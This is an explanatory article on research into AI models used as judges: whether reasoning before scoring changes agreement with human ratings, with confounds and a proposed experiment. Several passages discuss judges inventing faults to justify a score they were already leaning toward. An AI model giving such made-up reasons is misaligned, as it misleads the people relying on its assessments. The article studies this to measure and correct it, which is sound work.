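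Macocco and colleagues scored 1,200 texts themselves to provide the human scores. When the AI gave its score first, its agreement with the human scores, measured by weighted κ, was 0.78 for whether a text included a given topic, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for following an instruction. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce.

The new order also cut each judgement from about 150 tokens (pieces of text) to 10, which leaves no room for a real explanation, so the test in practice compared explaining first with hardly explaining at all. The texts were also short, at no more than about 100 tokens, and many of the bad ones kept repeating the same words, which a judge can notice without much reasoning.

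### Reasons reconstructed from human scores

Training a judge on people's reasons might make it reason more like them, but most collections of human judgments contain only scores. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a model to reconstruct the missing reasoning. They had it generate many candidates and kept only those that fit the human label, a method called rejection sampling. Training open-weight judges on this reasoning improved their agreement with people. The researchers also used it to write clearer guidelines for closed models, which then agreed better with people and with each other.

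Reasoning can lead to the same score a person gave without matching the person's own reasoning. It might even include an invented fault that happens to produce the right score. As with reward models trained on human critiques, the fair comparison is with a judge trained on the scores alone, because training on the scores could account for part of the gain.

### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Wang and colleagues compared a short explanation with none. Wenbo Zhang and colleagues compared long reasoning with a short explanation, since their "non-reasoning" prompt also asked the judge to explain itself briefly before the verdict. Both results could hold if a short explanation is worse than none and long reasoning is better than both.

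The amount of "long reasoning" varies widely between models. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models answered moral questions with their thinking modes on. Claude averaged 33 tokens of reasoning per question, and Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639, or 80 times as many.

Long reasoning helps most in mathematics and code, yet Llama's accuracy on those subjects rose from 70% to 82% when Wang and colleagues dropped its short explanation and used average scores. This may be because a few sentences are too short to check a solution but can still commit a small model to a verdict. Llama also scored each solution separately, whereas the Qwen3 models could compare two.

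The effect of writing reasons first also depends on the task. A judge can check the answer to a mathematics problem by doing the calculation, and the correct answer doesn't vary from person to person. No calculation can settle whether a story is engaging, and human ratings of such qualities are often averages over people who disagree. A judge that has reasoned its way to one score may match those averages less well than a judge that still gives weight to several scores.

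The format of the score is another difference. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) tested three judges with several scoring formats. The format explained 97% to 99% of the variation in structural features of the scores, such as how many levels the judges effectively used, while the choice of judge explained less than 0.5%. The choice of judge explained 49% of the variation in how often a judge's top choice matched the reference, and the format explained 39%, but one weak judge accounted for almost all of that 49%. A new prompt that changes both the order and the scale could therefore improve agreement even if the order has no effect.

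Agreement with human scores can also be measured in different ways. *RefGrader* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably flagged incorrect proofs but had trouble deciding how much partial credit they deserved. A test in which the judge only picks the better of two answers could miss that weakness, as well as any improvement that reasoning brings to partial credit.

### Testing whether invented reasons are to blame

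None of these experiments shows that invented reasons lowered agreement with people. Dropping an explanation removes the true reasons along with the false ones. It also changes the prompt, shortens the text the model works from and leaves the probabilities more spread out. Wang and colleagues could have found the same gains even if every explanation had been true.

A better experiment would keep the judge, the prompt and the text the same and change only the reasons. Several people would score each text without seeing the judge's output. The judge would then list its reasons as separate points, and experts would label each one real or invented. Finally, the judge would score the text again with one of these lists in place of its own:

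- the original list
- the list without the invented faults
- the list without the same number of real faults, matched for length and severity
- no list.

The third version is needed because deleting any complaint may raise the score. If the judge is usually too harsh, a higher score will be closer to the human one whether or not the complaint was true. The researchers should also record the average score, because deleting a complaint could move it from 3.6 to 3.9 while the most likely score stays at 4.

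Suppose the judge's scores differ from the human scores by 0.9 points on average with the original list of faults, and by 0.6 points with no list. Writing reasons has then added 0.3 points to the distance. If deleting the invented faults reduces the distance to 0.7, and deleting real ones doesn't reduce it, the invented faults account for about 0.2 of the 0.3. The remaining 0.1 must have another cause, such as the narrower probabilities.

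Deleting the invented faults might also leave the score unchanged, because the judge may have already been leaning toward a low score and made up a fault to justify it. The deletions would probably change the score more if the judge had to finalize its notes before scoring, because it would have less other information to base the score on.

The size of the problem also depends on how often judges invent faults. If a judge invents faults in one text out of ten, and this lowers the scores of those texts by an average of 0.2 points, the average score over all texts falls by only 0.02 points.
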